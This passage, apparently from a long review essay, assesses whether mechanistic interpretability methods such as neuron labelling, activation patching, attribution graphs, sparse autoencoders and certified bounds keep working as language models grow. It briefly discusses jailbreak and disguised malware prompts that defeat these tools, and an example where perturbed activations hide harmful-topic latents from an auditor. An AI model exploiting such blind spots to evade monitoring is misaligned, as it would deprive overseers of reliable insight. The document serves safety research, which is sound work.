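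Despite its title, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* measures how many neurons a model needs, not whether people can understand them. All 286,000 could still have clear labels. inneratom-ai has promised to test this with a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% claim and has invited criticism from Goodfire. As of 5 December 2026, neither the study nor a public response from Goodfire seems to have appeared.

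### From single neurons to the whole model

The 2026 studies are good evidence that researchers were too pessimistic about single neurons. Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions by intervening on the model, and Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion with different methods. The evidence that neurons stay equally readable as language models grow is much weaker. The 2023 study that found a decline used a poor explainer, and nobody seems to have repeated it with modern agents. The obvious experiment would be to run Tigges and colleagues' tests on every model size in one family, such as Gemma 3, with the same agents and thresholds.

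Even if the share of readable neurons stayed constant, a larger model would have more unexplained neurons. Suppose Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B held for every Gemma 3 model, so that 2 to 4% of the poles active on a token were not understood. The smallest model would then have 280 to 560 unexplained neurons active on each token, and the largest would have about 5,700 to 11,400. These neurons may matter little, or they may include the ones that handle unusual cases.

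Having people read so many neurons is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the roughly 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would cost nearly $5 million. AI agents could reduce that cost, and each model's neurons have to be described only once, but someone still has to check the descriptions.

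The choice of test texts could hide another weakness. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used and whether its results would hold on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). testingthewaters also proposed that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The BERT neuron's pattern vanished on a new dataset, and labels that work on ordinary text could similarly fail on the strange inputs that safety researchers care about most. A larger model can respond to more kinds of strange input.

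Neurons are also only part of a transformer. The residual stream may not be readable even if the neurons are. The two attention heads that completed repeated sequences were in a model with no MLP neurons.

Finally, a list of accurate labels doesn't explain how neurons combine, which was Potts's objection to Cammarata's essay. Among 14,000 active neurons there are about 98 million possible pairs, and among 286,000 there are about 41 billion. Most pairs probably have no important interaction, but the labels don't show which ones do. In Shone and Dunlap's work, the neurons involved in recalling a fact were readable, but making the model get the fact wrong usually required changing many of them. Someone could label all of those neurons correctly and still not know which ones the answer depended on, or which would have made up for the loss of another.

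## Whether circuit analysis works on large models

The early successes of circuit analysis came from small models, and its record on larger ones is mixed.

### Activation patching

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts, on GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They studied sentences like the one about Anna and Tom in the shop, which breaks off after "Anna gave a book to". The basic procedure is:

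1. Run the model on this sentence, which it should complete with "Tom", and record its scores for both names.
2. Run it on a matching sentence in which Tom gives the book, so that the answer is "Anna", and save the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with its saved value from the second.
4. Measure how far the model's preference has moved from "Tom" towards "Anna".
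5. Repeat this for the other components, then look for the ones that feed the most important.

The result is the head's total effect, including any changes it causes in later components. To isolate its effect on a single later component, researchers change only what that component receives. Apart from normalisation, a component's input $x$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so they can subtract the head's original output and add the saved one:

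$$x' = x - a_{\text{original}} + a_{\text{saved}}$$

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. One group detects the repeated name, another stops the model attending to it, and a third copies the other name to the output. They also found backup heads that compensate when another head is disabled, a form of self-repair, so patching one head at a time can understate that head's importance.

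### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether circuit analysis scales by applying it to Chinchilla, a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. This is the study that Hendrycks and Hiscott listed among the field's disappointments. It examined how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it determines which answer is right.

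Smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't do this. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The study can't show whether a circuit gets harder to find as a model grows, because the smaller models had no such circuit.

Finding the important components went well. Just 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to choosing the right letter. When the researchers copied in the activity of all 45 from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Earlier heads supply them with information from the text of that answer.

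Explaining what the correct letter heads compute was harder. How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on how well a query vector at the current token matches a key vector at the earlier one. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these vectors to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that the dimensions encoded an item's position in a list. If so, the compressed heads should have worked equally well when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. They recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the heads apparently also use something specific to the usual letters.

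Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They also treated each MLP layer as a single unit and did only preliminary work on the earlier parts of the circuit.

The tools for locating components thus worked on a much larger model, but the explanation of those components was incomplete. Model size may not be the reason, because most explanations of small models had not been put through the test that this one failed. Lieberum and colleagues note that earlier circuit work on small models had usually identified which components mattered without closely examining what information they carried.

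### Attribution graphs

A whole MLP layer can do many unrelated things, so it is a poor unit for a detailed explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which break the computation behind a single output into much smaller parts.

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. An SAE reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Researchers then build a graph in six steps:

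1. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers, which gives a "replacement model".
2. For one prompt, they add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLP layers. They also hold attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run.
3. They calculate the direct effect of each active latent on later latents and on the output.
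4. They prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. They group similar latents by hand, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.
6. They suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the effects in step 3 are simple to calculate. If a latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the weight connecting it to a later latent $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, then

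$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The input to $t$ is the sum of all such effects, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. After step 2, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes correct every difference between the two. An error node has no inputs and no interpretation, so a graph that relies heavily on them explains little.

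Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes but also loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph can still include hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used this method to trace the Dallas–Texas–Austin chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but barely changed those for naming a capital. Replacing the "Texas" latents with those for California made the model answer "Sacramento". The graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the two-step chain was only part of the explanation.

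Changes in the model's answer are better evidence for the graph than changes in its latents, because the researchers hold part of the network fixed during these tests, which guarantees that some effects on latents will match the graph.

### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases come from these successes. In one, Haiku chooses the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it, but they found such planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

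For a small 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied in addition to Haiku, the replacement model without error nodes matched the original's most likely next token in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a person a few hours to understand each circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Suppose a 50-word prompt takes three hours. A 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours if the time grew in proportion to length, and it could take longer because later words can depend on any earlier ones. The work grows with the length of the text, whatever the size of the model.

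Several of the failures also have little to do with model size. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. On a multiple-choice question, Haiku's graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to the "B" option, but not how it had identified that option as correct. Patching had already revealed part of that mechanism in Chinchilla. Attribution graphs also miss the interesting part of how a model completes a repeated sequence, which Elhage and colleagues had explained in a two-layer model in 2021.

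Error nodes caused a different kind of failure. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitalisation and scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. Such prompts are unlike the transcoder's training data, but they are the kind safety researchers most want to understand.

### Evidence of decline in a larger model

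Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders on both the 18-layer model and Haiku, which allows a limited comparison of model sizes.

| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 10 million | 30 million |
| Latents active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The error was almost twice as high for Haiku, although its transcoder had three times as many latents and used nearly three times as many at once. This agrees with the finding that larger models need wider SAEs. But Anthropic has not published the size of either model, so outsiders can't tell whether tripling the number of latents matched the increase in model size. The error was still falling as the transcoders grew, and the researchers report "large but diminishing returns" from larger transcoders in how completely the graphs explain an output.

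The researchers also compared how the original model and the version with error nodes and fixed attention responded to the same changes in latents. One layer later, the responses had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences then accumulated from layer to layer. This suggests that deeper models will have less faithful graphs, if the differences accumulate in the same way in other models.

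As the transcoders grew, the direction of the responses became slightly less faithful and their magnitude became much less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in magnitude arise because the model with fixed components doesn't recalculate normalisation after a change. If so, a better method might fix much of the problem without a larger transcoder.

### Circuits made of neurons

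Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce avoided error nodes by building circuits from neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents".

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness when the researchers held the rest at their average activations. Disabling only those 200 almost eliminated the model's preference for the right verb.

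Two changes made the circuits this small. Earlier studies had often used the output of an MLP layer, which mixes its neurons together. The researchers instead used the activations of the individual neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also scored neurons with RelP, the improved attribution method from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, which needs one backward pass, while the previous method needed ten.

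Connections were less sparse than neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. A person could read 200 neuron labels in an afternoon but could not read 100,000 connections in that time.

They also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model and found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups much like those Anthropic had found in Haiku. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except the one representing states in general. For most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The explanation based on the 23 neurons is clear, but the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to understand, and the other 234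 also mattered.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found an even smaller circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. The circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. In a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", ten neurons respond to the plural subject, the head carries that information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there affect the choice between "is" and "are".

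Setting the circuit to its average activations removed 78% of the preference for the right verb. Replacing its activations with those from the sentence's singular or plural counterpart moved the preference 83% of the way to the other verb. The circuit worked almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb. A second head also carries some of the same information, so the circuit is not the whole mechanism. Building the circuit took several judgement calls and some hand-picked neurons, so the process would be hard to repeat for thousands of behaviours.

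### Automating the work

Researchers can already automate much of the search for components. Gradient methods such as RelP avoid the many separate runs that slowed early automated searches, so a larger model mainly increases the compute needed for a single backward pass.

Interpreting the result still takes most of the human time. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group latents automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They also mislabelled some latents involved in addition, where they could check their labels exactly. They expect labels for fuzzier behaviour, such as refusals, to be less reliable. Arora and colleagues say that even a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They say their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), largely addresses this by automating the whole process, including the descriptions.

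More groups can now check such claims. Anthropic supported the release of an open-source library for finding circuits, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a set of replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Whether interactions multiply too fast

*Not All Attention Is Equal* makes a common argument against scaling circuit analysis, which is that components can combine in many more ways in a large model. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers combined, which form about 12,000 pairs. Chinchilla has 5,200, which form about 13.5 million pairs. The number of longer routes grows even faster with depth. If information can pass through or skip each attention or MLP layer, GPT-2 small has about 17 million possible routes and Chinchilla has more than $10^{48}$.

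A large model has too many possible interactions between components for anyone to test them all, but a behaviour may depend on very few of them. In Chinchilla, 45 components were mostly responsible for the final step of choosing an answer letter, and in Llama 3.1 8B, 200 neurons controlled subject-verb agreement. Gradient methods can also find such components without testing every combination. The number of possible interactions is therefore a weak argument against finding circuits in large models.

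There is more reason to doubt that researchers can understand everything the circuits do. The agreement circuit has 100,000 connections, a small share of all possible connections in the model but far too many to read. Explaining attention would add more to read, because the match between a query and a key depends on pairs of latents, one from each token. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "quadratic explosion in complexity". Their small model has 88 latents active at each token, which gives up to 7,744 pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. Haiku has 235, which gives up to 55,225. Most of those pairs may have no effect, but researchers need a reliable way to discard the ones that don't.

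Grammatical agreement and choosing a multiple-choice letter are also unusually simple behaviours with clear right answers. Small circuits for them don't show that the circuit for a complex decision, such as whether to deceive a user, would also be small.

### The same task in models of different sizes

Circuits for subject–verb agreement allow a rough comparison across model sizes. According to Yao and colleagues, earlier researchers found such circuits with fewer than 250 nodes, mostly SAE latents, in both Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Together with the roughly 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, these results show no obvious growth in circuit size across a more than hundredfold range of model sizes. But the studies used different units and standards of success, so moderate growth could have gone unnoticed.

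In 2024, Tigges and colleagues compared model sizes more directly by tracing subject-verb agreement and three other tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same algorithms and types of components appeared at different sizes, but larger models tended to have larger circuits. Yao and colleagues point out that this study worked with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so it doesn't show how the number of neurons in a circuit changes with model size. If the algorithm stays the same, an explanation from a small model may still apply to a larger one, although researchers have more parts to check.

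Some mechanisms look clearer or more general in larger models. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku and an 18-layer model add 36 and 59. In both, one set of latents estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes its last digit, but the pattern was clearer in Haiku. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of latents shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. One explanation could therefore cover a behaviour in several languages.

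None of these results measure whether attribution graphs become less faithful on a fixed task as models grow. The 50% match rate for the 18-layer model and the one-in-four success rate for Haiku are different measures, so comparing them can't show a trend.

A controlled comparison would also need several training runs at each size. With only one, researchers could easily mistake fluctuations in circuit size for an effect of scale. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject were needed to control at least half of Pythia-1B's agreement behaviour. Their estimate fell from 42 neurons to 21 and then rose to 41 as training continued, even though the model had learned agreement before the first count. In two of ten runs of a 410-million-parameter model, the circuit grew sharply after training became unstable.

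## What would count as a real ceiling

Claims that a method has a ceiling vary in strength, and each needs different evidence. They range from observing that a curve has flattened in the results so far to proving that no method could do better.

### From a flat curve to a proof

The weakest claim is that a curve flattens over the range tested. To support it, researchers need enough measurements to show that the flattening is larger than the differences between training runs. The claim does not extend beyond that range.

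A fitted floor is a stronger claim, because it extends the curve to sizes nobody has tried. The result depends heavily on the choice of formula. In an invented example, let $x$ be a dictionary's width as a multiple of the narrowest one. Suppose the dictionary's error follows either $0.2 + 0.3x^{-0.3}$, which has a floor of 0.2, or $0.5x^{-0.157}$, which has none.

| Width | Error with a floor | Error without a floor |
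|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.448 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.402 |
| 8 | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.169 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.057 |

Over the first eightfold increase in width, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.005, which is too little to tell them apart in practice. The fit that gave a floor of 0.240 for Llama-3.1 8B covered an eightfold range. Convincing evidence of a floor would require dictionaries trained to convergence over a much wider range of widths, and a formula that correctly predicted the error of a dictionary wider than any used to fit it.

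Even a well-supported floor applies to only one method. To show a limit shared by all known methods, researchers would have to find that methods with different assumptions fail on the same task in the same model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders both rely on sparse combinations of fixed directions, so the failure of both is only slightly stronger evidence than the failure of one. Researchers would also need to know that the model contained a mechanism to find, for instance because they had trained one into it.

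The strongest claim of a ceiling is a proved lower bound. This requires an exact definition of an explanation, a theorem that no method with a given budget can find one, and evidence that the theorem applies to trained networks. Such theorems exist for circuits, but it is unclear how much they restrict work on trained models.

### Proofs about finding circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up a transformer's MLP layers. One of the problems it covers is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input when all the other neurons are removed.

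Many versions of this problem are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Limiting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty. Many versions also stay hard when the algorithm is allowed to return a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one, or to be wrong occasionally.

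The theorem covers all multilayer perceptrons, including trained ones. But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and the networks that training produces may be much easier. Adolfi and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that nobody yet knows what special structure would make trained networks easier. They also point out that existing search methods often return conflicting or unfaithful circuits, as one would expect if the problem were hard in practice. But those results could have other causes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the circuit a search finds can depend heavily on the chosen performance measure and the threshold for success.

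Adolfi and colleagues prove that small changes to the question make some searches feasible, including one for a "quasi-minimal" circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without, but it may also contain superfluous ones. Suppose a model's neurons are listed in any order and switched on one at a time. If the behaviour is absent with all of them off and present with all of them on, it must appear when some neuron on the list is switched on. Researchers can find such a neuron without testing every step, by repeatedly halving the part of the list that contains it. For the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, this would take 19 tests. The resulting circuit might still be far too large to read.

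*Circuit Stability* partly avoids the problem in another way, by giving every connection a strength instead of classifying it as inside or outside the circuit. The hardness results therefore apply to particular definitions of an explanation, and researchers can choose others. Similarly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites proofs that no attribution method can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models, but methods might still meet weaker requirements or work on narrower classes.

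### Guarantees for dictionaries

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something more hopeful than the title suggests. Their theorem concerns a procedure for certifying that an SAE or transcoder stays close to the model even on the worst input in a given region. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Record the layer's activations for a sentence and for paraphrases of it.
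2. Draw a box around those activations.
3. Calculate an outer limit on the tool's error anywhere in the box, by replacing each nonlinear step with a straight line plus a margin for error.
4. Find the smallest number $\delta$ for which this calculation guarantees

$$\|h - \hat h\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the box}$$

The left-hand side is the largest error in any single dimension. For a transcoder, the error is measured against the MLP layer's output. Ladner and Althoff prove that the guarantee holds whenever the procedure returns a value of $\delta$. They also search the box for points with large errors, so the true worst case lies between the largest error they find and the limit they certify.

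They studied five models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and did most of the verification on GPT-2. The gap between tool and model in GPT-2 was substantial and grew in later layers. The errors found by searching grew too, so an overcautious proof can't explain the pattern. They then retrained GPT-2's SAE at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the whole range of possible errors. The certified limit on the error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active latents fell by 81% to 13.9. Most of the certified gap at that layer therefore came from how the SAE was trained, which is evidence of a weak tool rather than a ceiling.

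Trained models meet the assumptions of the single-layer theorem, and the procedure also ran on the tools for Llama 3.2 1B. The guarantee does not yet extend to a whole model. Chaining the guarantees requires each layer's box to contain everything the previous layer could produce from its own box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box was about five times too small. Making it larger would weaken the guarantee, because a larger box contains worse cases.

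A box also contains activations that no sentence produces. The paper's main example is a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with equipment available online. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" defines a small box, and a search found a point inside it where all four biology-related latents dropped out of the top eight. An auditor reading the latents at that point might think the request harmless, but the point may not be the activation of any real sentence.

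Their comparisons between models show no clear effect of size. They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest latents before and after rewording a sentence, where 1 means that all 20 stayed the same. For SAEs, the average overlap in the worst cases they found was 0.13 in GPT-2 and 0.54 in the larger Gemma 2 2B. For transcoders, it was 0.54 in GPT-2 and 0.31 in Gemma 2 2B. Some of these changes in latents may reflect real changes in the model's processing, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases.

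### When several explanations fit equally well

Explanations can also fail when there is no error left to reduce. Suppose a network works out the same answer along two separate routes, and still gets it right when researchers keep either route alone. Each route is a faithful circuit with no unnecessary parts, so those two standards give no reason to prefer one. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable because the evidence doesn't single out one explanation.

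*Dead Salmons* makes this precise by treating interpretability as an estimation problem. Researchers choose a set of questions about the model, including what would happen under various interventions, and a class of allowed explanations. An explanation $e$ then has an average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\, D\big(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e\big)$$

where $\mu$ determines how often each question comes up and $D$ measures the error. If even the best allowed explanation has a high $L$, explanations of that kind can't describe the model well. This is the closest counterpart to a floor. If several incompatible explanations share the lowest $L$, the problem is non-identifiable, and more data on the same questions won't resolve it.

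Different questions might separate the candidate explanations. In the two-route example, researchers could disable both routes at once, or force one of them to carry a wrong answer and see how the output changes. Non-identifiability therefore depends on both the network and the questions researchers ask, and it is not a ceiling if further interventions would separate the candidates. For probes and attribution, many explanations fit because the allowed class of explanations is so flexible, so the main remedy is to restrict that class.

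The best evidence on how often this happens comes from toy models. *Dead Salmons* reports that exhaustive searches of these models found many incompatible circuits, even among those that were both faithful and minimal. Large models probably meet the conditions too, because they contain redundant components, such as the backup heads in GPT-2. But nobody can list every circuit in a large model, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

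Spurious explanations could well become a bigger problem as models grow. *Dead Salmons* argues that when explanations are non-identifiable, the chance of finding a spurious one that fits rises with the number and complexity of the candidates. A larger model offers more candidates. This would be a real decline in interpretability, but it might not show up in faithfulness scores because each spurious explanation would score well.

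### Tests that separate a ceiling from a weak tool

Five kinds of experiment would help to distinguish the two.

| Test | Evidence for a ceiling | Evidence for a weak tool |
|---|---|---|
| Vary width, sparsity, training data and architecture together | The error levels off in about the same place for every combination | Some combination removes most of the floor |
| Fix the task and vary only model size within one family | The best result from any available tool gets worse with size | Only some tools get worse |
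| Measure behaviour as well as reconstruction | Predictions of behaviour stop improving too | Better tools keep improving those predictions |
| Change the unit of analysis | Neurons, latents and whole layers all leave the same behaviour unexplained | One unit explains what another could not |
| Include null models | The advantage over a null model shrinks with size for every tool | A better tool restores the advantage |

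The first test has to vary its settings in combination because they interact. For example, a wider dictionary needs more data, so widening it alone can produce a false plateau. Testing every combination of four widths, three levels of sparsity, three amounts of data and two architectures would require 72 training runs for a single layer of a single model.

Testing different architectures is especially important because different causes can produce the same slope in an error curve. In the model that Michaud and colleagues analysed, the error follows a smooth power law whether new latents represent rarer concepts or pile up on curved shapes. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing a dictionary in which one entry covers a whole curved shape. If its error fell much faster, straight directions had been the problem, which would favour Amodei's expectation of progress through better dictionaries.

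A test of the effect of model size needs a task that even the smallest model performs well. The multiple-choice task in Chinchilla did not meet this requirement. The test also needs a known target, so researchers could train the same hidden mechanism into every model in a family and check which tools find it. If every tool found it in the small models and none did in the large ones, pessimists would have much better evidence for a ceiling than they have now. If a newer tool later found it in the large models, the earlier failures would not have marked a ceiling.

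Researchers could measure behaviour by asking people or an AI judge to predict the effect of an intervention, with and without the explanation. Accurate predictions made with a tool that has a high reconstruction error would favour the pragmatists' view. If reconstruction improved but predictions did not, reconstruction error would be a poor measure of progress. If neurons allowed better predictions than latents as models grew, that would favour Cammarata's view.

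Null models matter more in scaling studies than elsewhere because scores can rise with model size even in random networks. One null, a network with random weights, shows how much structure comes from the text and the architecture. Another, a partly trained copy of the model, can show whether the structure appeared before the model learned the skill that the structure is supposed to explain.

### Which inputs need explaining

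All these tests depend on the choice of text. *Dead Salmons* treats the inputs as part of the system to be explained, so an explanation can be right for one set of inputs and wrong for another. Adolfi and colleagues similarly distinguish local circuits, which must match the model on particular known inputs, from global circuits, which must match it on every possible input. They prove that finding a local circuit and finding a global one differ in difficulty. The distinction helps explain why a circuit can pass its tests and fail on other inputs.

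testingthewaters argued in November 2026 that this matters because the original purpose of reverse-engineering networks was to anticipate behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Success on ordinary text is weak evidence of that ability. Besides gibberish and jailbreaks, the post suggests testing "glitch tokens", which are rare strings that make models behave strangely, and texts that developers emphasise late in training, such as system prompts and constitutions.

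Another suggestion in the post would work especially well for comparing models of different sizes. Researchers would generate a random environment with partly hidden rules, give the model a list of recent observations and ask it to predict the next one. The model couldn't have memorised the answer, and the researchers would know the rules it had to work out. They could also adjust the difficulty so that models of every size could do the task.

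The post proposes experiments but doesn't report any. If explanations of larger models got worse only on unusual inputs, studies based on ordinary text would have missed the decline that matters most for safety. Retraining the tools on unusual inputs would then show whether the tools' training data had caused the decline. The retrained SAE for GPT-2 is encouraging, though its unusual inputs were only variations on ordinary sentences.

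### Models built to be interpretable

When a post-hoc method fails on a large model, the cause could be the method or the model. Models built to be interpretable offer a comparison. In August 2026, Guide Labs, a company that trains such models, published a study of how they scale. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* summarises the results, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the details.

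Guide Labs started with two kinds of language model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens. It trained both with and without a "concept module", over a roughly thousandfold range of compute. At each of four compute budgets, it trained four to six sizes of model, so it could separate the effect of parameters from that of training data. The module sits between the last transformer layer and the output, and splits the vector it receives into three parts:

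$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

$\hat k$ is built from a library of more than 33,000 human-labeled concepts, $\hat u$ from further concepts the model learns during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output step is linear, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each part adds to any token's score.

The study fitted two formulas to each of four measures of interpretability, one based on compute $C$ and the other on parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$:

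$$m = m_\infty \pm \frac{a}{C^{b}}, \qquad m = m_\infty \pm \left(\frac{a_1}{P^{b_1}} + \frac{a_2}{D^{b_2}}\right)$$

The constant $m_\infty$ is the value the measure $m$ would approach at unlimited scale. All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of model. Increasing model size mainly improved how well the models detected labelled concepts and kept them separate from discovered ones, while more data mainly improved the match between concepts and their labels. Guide Labs then used the smaller models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model it trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

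| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of labelled and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output that passes through concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match with human labels, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

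Overlap was lower than the compute formula predicted, as Guide Labs emphasises, but about two and a half times the prediction of the other formula, which explained more of the variation between the smaller models. Overlap also rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, a problem that had not appeared in smaller experiments. For several measures, the data from small models do not curve enough to show where improvement would stop, so the fitted limit is just the best possible score. The study therefore can't rule out a plateau.

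The measures also cover only part of what people usually want from interpretability. The 0.876 figure includes discovered concepts, which have no human labels and outnumber the labelled ones three to one. The other 12% passes through the remainder, which Guide Labs kept because removing it made the model less capable. The module shows which concepts contribute to the output, but not how the transformer beneath it computed them.

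Steering was also disappointing after the main training run. Steering through the module scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept and quality, while prompting the model scored 1.16. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Guide Labs blamed the lack of steering during training and added a training phase that included it.

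Guide Labs has an obvious interest in showing that its approach scales and that explaining ordinary models after training does not, but its comparison with ordinary models is still informative. Adding the module only slightly changed how prediction loss improved with compute, and Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. If such models keep becoming more readable while staying competitive, then size alone doesn't make a network hard to explain. That would count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's suggestion that the complexity that makes models powerful also makes them opaque. The more likely obstacle would be that nothing in ordinary training makes a network arrange its concepts in a form that later tools can recover.

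That would not show that post-hoc methods have a ceiling, since a better method might still recover those concepts. Researchers could test for one more directly by training SAEs on Guide Labs' models with the concept module at each size and measuring what share of the 33,000 labelled directions the SAEs recover. If that share fell as the models grew, the SAEs would be missing more of the structure known to be there. Training SAEs on the matching versions without the module would show whether ordinary models are even harder for SAEs to interpret.

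### Compute and labour

A method that is too expensive for anyone to use has not reached a ceiling, but a developer with a release date may not care about the difference. A rough calculation shows how large the expense can be. A dictionary with $n$ latents for a residual stream of $d$ dimensions has about $2nd$ parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For $T$ tokens, the total is

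$$6 \times 2nd \times T = 12\,ndT$$

Training a dictionary with 4,096 dimensions and 1 million latents on 16 billion tokens, as many as Google used for its dictionaries of that width, would take about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. That is 1.1% of the $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ used to train Steerling-8B. Dictionaries for 32 layers would take about 35%, or about 130% with the 60 billion tokens that each may need to converge. These percentages would be much lower for a model trained on more text, and an efficient implementation can reduce the number of operations by skipping inactive latents in the decoder.

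Greater accuracy is far more expensive. If the number of tokens needed grows as $n^{0.65}$, training compute grows as $n^{1.65}$. According to the GPT-4 scaling law, halving the reducible error with 32 active latents takes about 71 times as many latents. The compute would then rise by a factor of

$$71^{1.65} \approx 1{,}100$$

Dictionaries take a growing share of compute in larger models only if the required dictionary width, $n$, rises quickly enough. Suppose developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, $P$, and a model's depth and the width of its stream both grow as $P^{1/3}$. Pretraining compute then grows as $P^2$, while the compute for dictionaries at every layer grows as $n^{1.65}P^{2/3}$. The dictionaries' share stays constant if $n$ grows as about $P^{0.8}$, and falls if $n$ grows more slowly. Gao and colleagues showed that larger models need wider dictionaries,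 but outsiders can't calculate the exponent without knowing the models' sizes.

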